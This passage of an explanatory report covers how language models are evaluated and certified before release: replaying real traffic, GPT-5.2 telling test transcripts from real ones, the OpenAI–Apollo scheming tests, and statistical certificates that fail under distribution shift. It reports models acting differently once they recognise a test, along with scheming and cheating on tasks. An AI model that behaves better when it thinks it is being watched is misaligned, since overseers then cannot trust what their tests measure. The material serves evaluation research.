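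Testing models that use tools is also difficult, because a new model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' responses. In a trial on its employees' coding sessions, a third model was given a real session and an imitated one and had to pick the real one. If it could not distinguish them, it would choose the imitation 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had little information, and 49.5% of the time when that model also had the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses.

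Replay can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from ordinary use or a test. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

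A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so while working on it. Williams and colleagues therefore also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. They looked for statements that it was being tested, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will check or score the answer. The table compares real conversations with two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, one for cheating on tasks and the other for scheming, which means covertly acting against instructions.

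| Measure | Real conversations | Tests for cheating and scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript recognised as a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9% or more |
| Reasoning states that this is a test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about the checking or scoring | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

All three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

The scheming tests come from work that OpenAI published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The two organisations found that models were less likely to act covertly when aware of being tested. Williams and colleagues likewise report that reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

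The validity of a test depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1% of cases when it sees no sign of a test and in 0.1% when it recognises one. If it recognises 76% of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.1% + 0.24 × 1% = 0.32%, about a third of the 1% rate in use.

Reweighting can't correct the gap between tests and use if nearly every test case contains clues that real conversations lack. Discarding the cases in which the model's reasoning mentions a test isn't enough either. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test in at most 26.8% of the alignment cases, although the model could recognise almost all of them as tests when asked.

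When a model recognises that it is being tested, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones do. If the model deceives its user despite recognising the test, developers have good reason to worry, although it may also misbehave because the scenario looks unreal. If it behaves well, developers can't tell whether it would have done so without the clues that gave the test away.

### What certificates for language models cover

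Language models add a complication to ordinary statistical guarantees, because developers choose many settings after looking at the results. They try different instructions, degrees of randomness and numbers of attempts per question, then report the combination that did best. Part of its advantage is usually luck. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, provide a guarantee that allows for this. If a developer compares M combinations on n labelled questions, then with probability at least 1 − δ every combination satisfies

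kl(measured error, true error) ≤ [log M + log(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ)] / n,

where kl(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. The developer may stop collecting questions at any time and choose any combination, as long as the list of combinations was fixed in advance.

This freedom makes the limit looser. With 256 questions, three combinations and no errors, the certificate's upper limit on the error rate is 7.0%, whereas the 3/n rule gives about 1.2% for a single combination and a fixed number of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had a measured error rate of 3.9% on 659 school mathematics questions, and the certificate limited its true error rate to 10.9%. Its error rate on fresh questions was also 3.9%. Ordinary limits were much tighter but less reliable. When Li and Long repeated the selection on thousands of random samples, an ordinary limit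 that should have failed 5% of the time failed in up to 22.5% of the samples, while their certificate never failed.

The guarantee requires questions drawn independently from the deployment distribution. Li and Long write that if that distribution shifts, the guarantee "applies to the calibration distribution, not the shifted one". A certificate based on school mathematics problems therefore doesn't cover a tutoring service whose pupils ask about geometry homework or paste in half a question. The certificate also covers only errors that the labels record, so a model could pass while giving false explanations for correct answers.

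Li and Long's analysis of voting shows how a setting that helps in tests can hurt in the field when the mix of questions changes. Developers often have a model answer a question several times and take the most common answer. This raises accuracy if the right answer is the model's most likely one, and lowers it if a wrong answer is. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones. Voting with nine answers changes these figures to 73% and 27%. If 80% of the test questions are easy, voting raises accuracy from 56% to 64%. If only 20% of the field questions are easy, it lowers accuracy from 44% to 36%. Hard questions of this kind are common. On 28.4% of the problems in a competition mathematics set, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same wrong answer more often than the right one in nine attempts.

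A certificate can also become invalid when the model's configuration changes, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines conformal predictors that developers calibrate under one configuration of a model and run under another. Across eight models and twelve configurations, the effects were large and followed no consistent pattern between models and datasets. An operator therefore can't correct for such a change with a rule of thumb and has to recalibrate.

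Severe shifts may be easy to notice. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated conformal sets for computer-security models on one dataset and used them on another. The coverage guarantee failed, and the theory provides no certified warning of such failures. But in all twelve comparisons, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty, meaning that no answer was plausible enough to include. Empty sets should be rare if conditions match, so an operator can see the problem without labels. Milder shifts may not produce such a clear sign.

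### Certifying narrow uses or sampling real traffic

One response to these limits is to certify language models only for narrow uses. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort discharge letters into 50 categories. The letters come from one source, each has a correct category, and the hospital can freeze the model and its settings. The hospital can then certify the model with the same methods as any other classifier, including audits of randomly chosen letters. Certifying the same model as a general assistant would require a representative sample of everything people will ask and a definition of a wrong answer for every request.

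Conformal guarantees require test and field cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* describes this assumption as difficult to justify for models in use. It recommends methods designed for changing conditions, and doesn't conclude that guarantees are impossible for general-purpose models.

On the opposite view, a language model's field conditions are easier to observe than an aircraft's. An airline with 120 landings a day would need about 30 years to record as many landings as the number of conversations OpenAI analysed. A chat service stores its inputs as text, so a developer can replay them to a new model before releasing it. Within weeks of release, the developer can compare the forecast rates with the actual ones and correct the forecasting method.

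The evidence favours the second view for common kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. Forecasts from recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, which is accurate enough to tell a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. But an error of a factor of 21 is also possible, so an authority should want a wide margin and a new measurement after each release. A sample of past conversations provides little reassurance about failures that are rare and severe, or that attackers provoke, and restricting the model to narrow uses is safer in those cases.

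The traffic is also visible mainly to the company that wants approval. OpenAI says that outside evaluators generally can't see such evidence because the conversations are private. They can replay WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts made that way were off by an average factor of 2.44 and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less only 64% of the time. To check a developer's forecast independently, a regulator would need either access to recent conversations under privacy rules or an auditor to run the replay inside the company.
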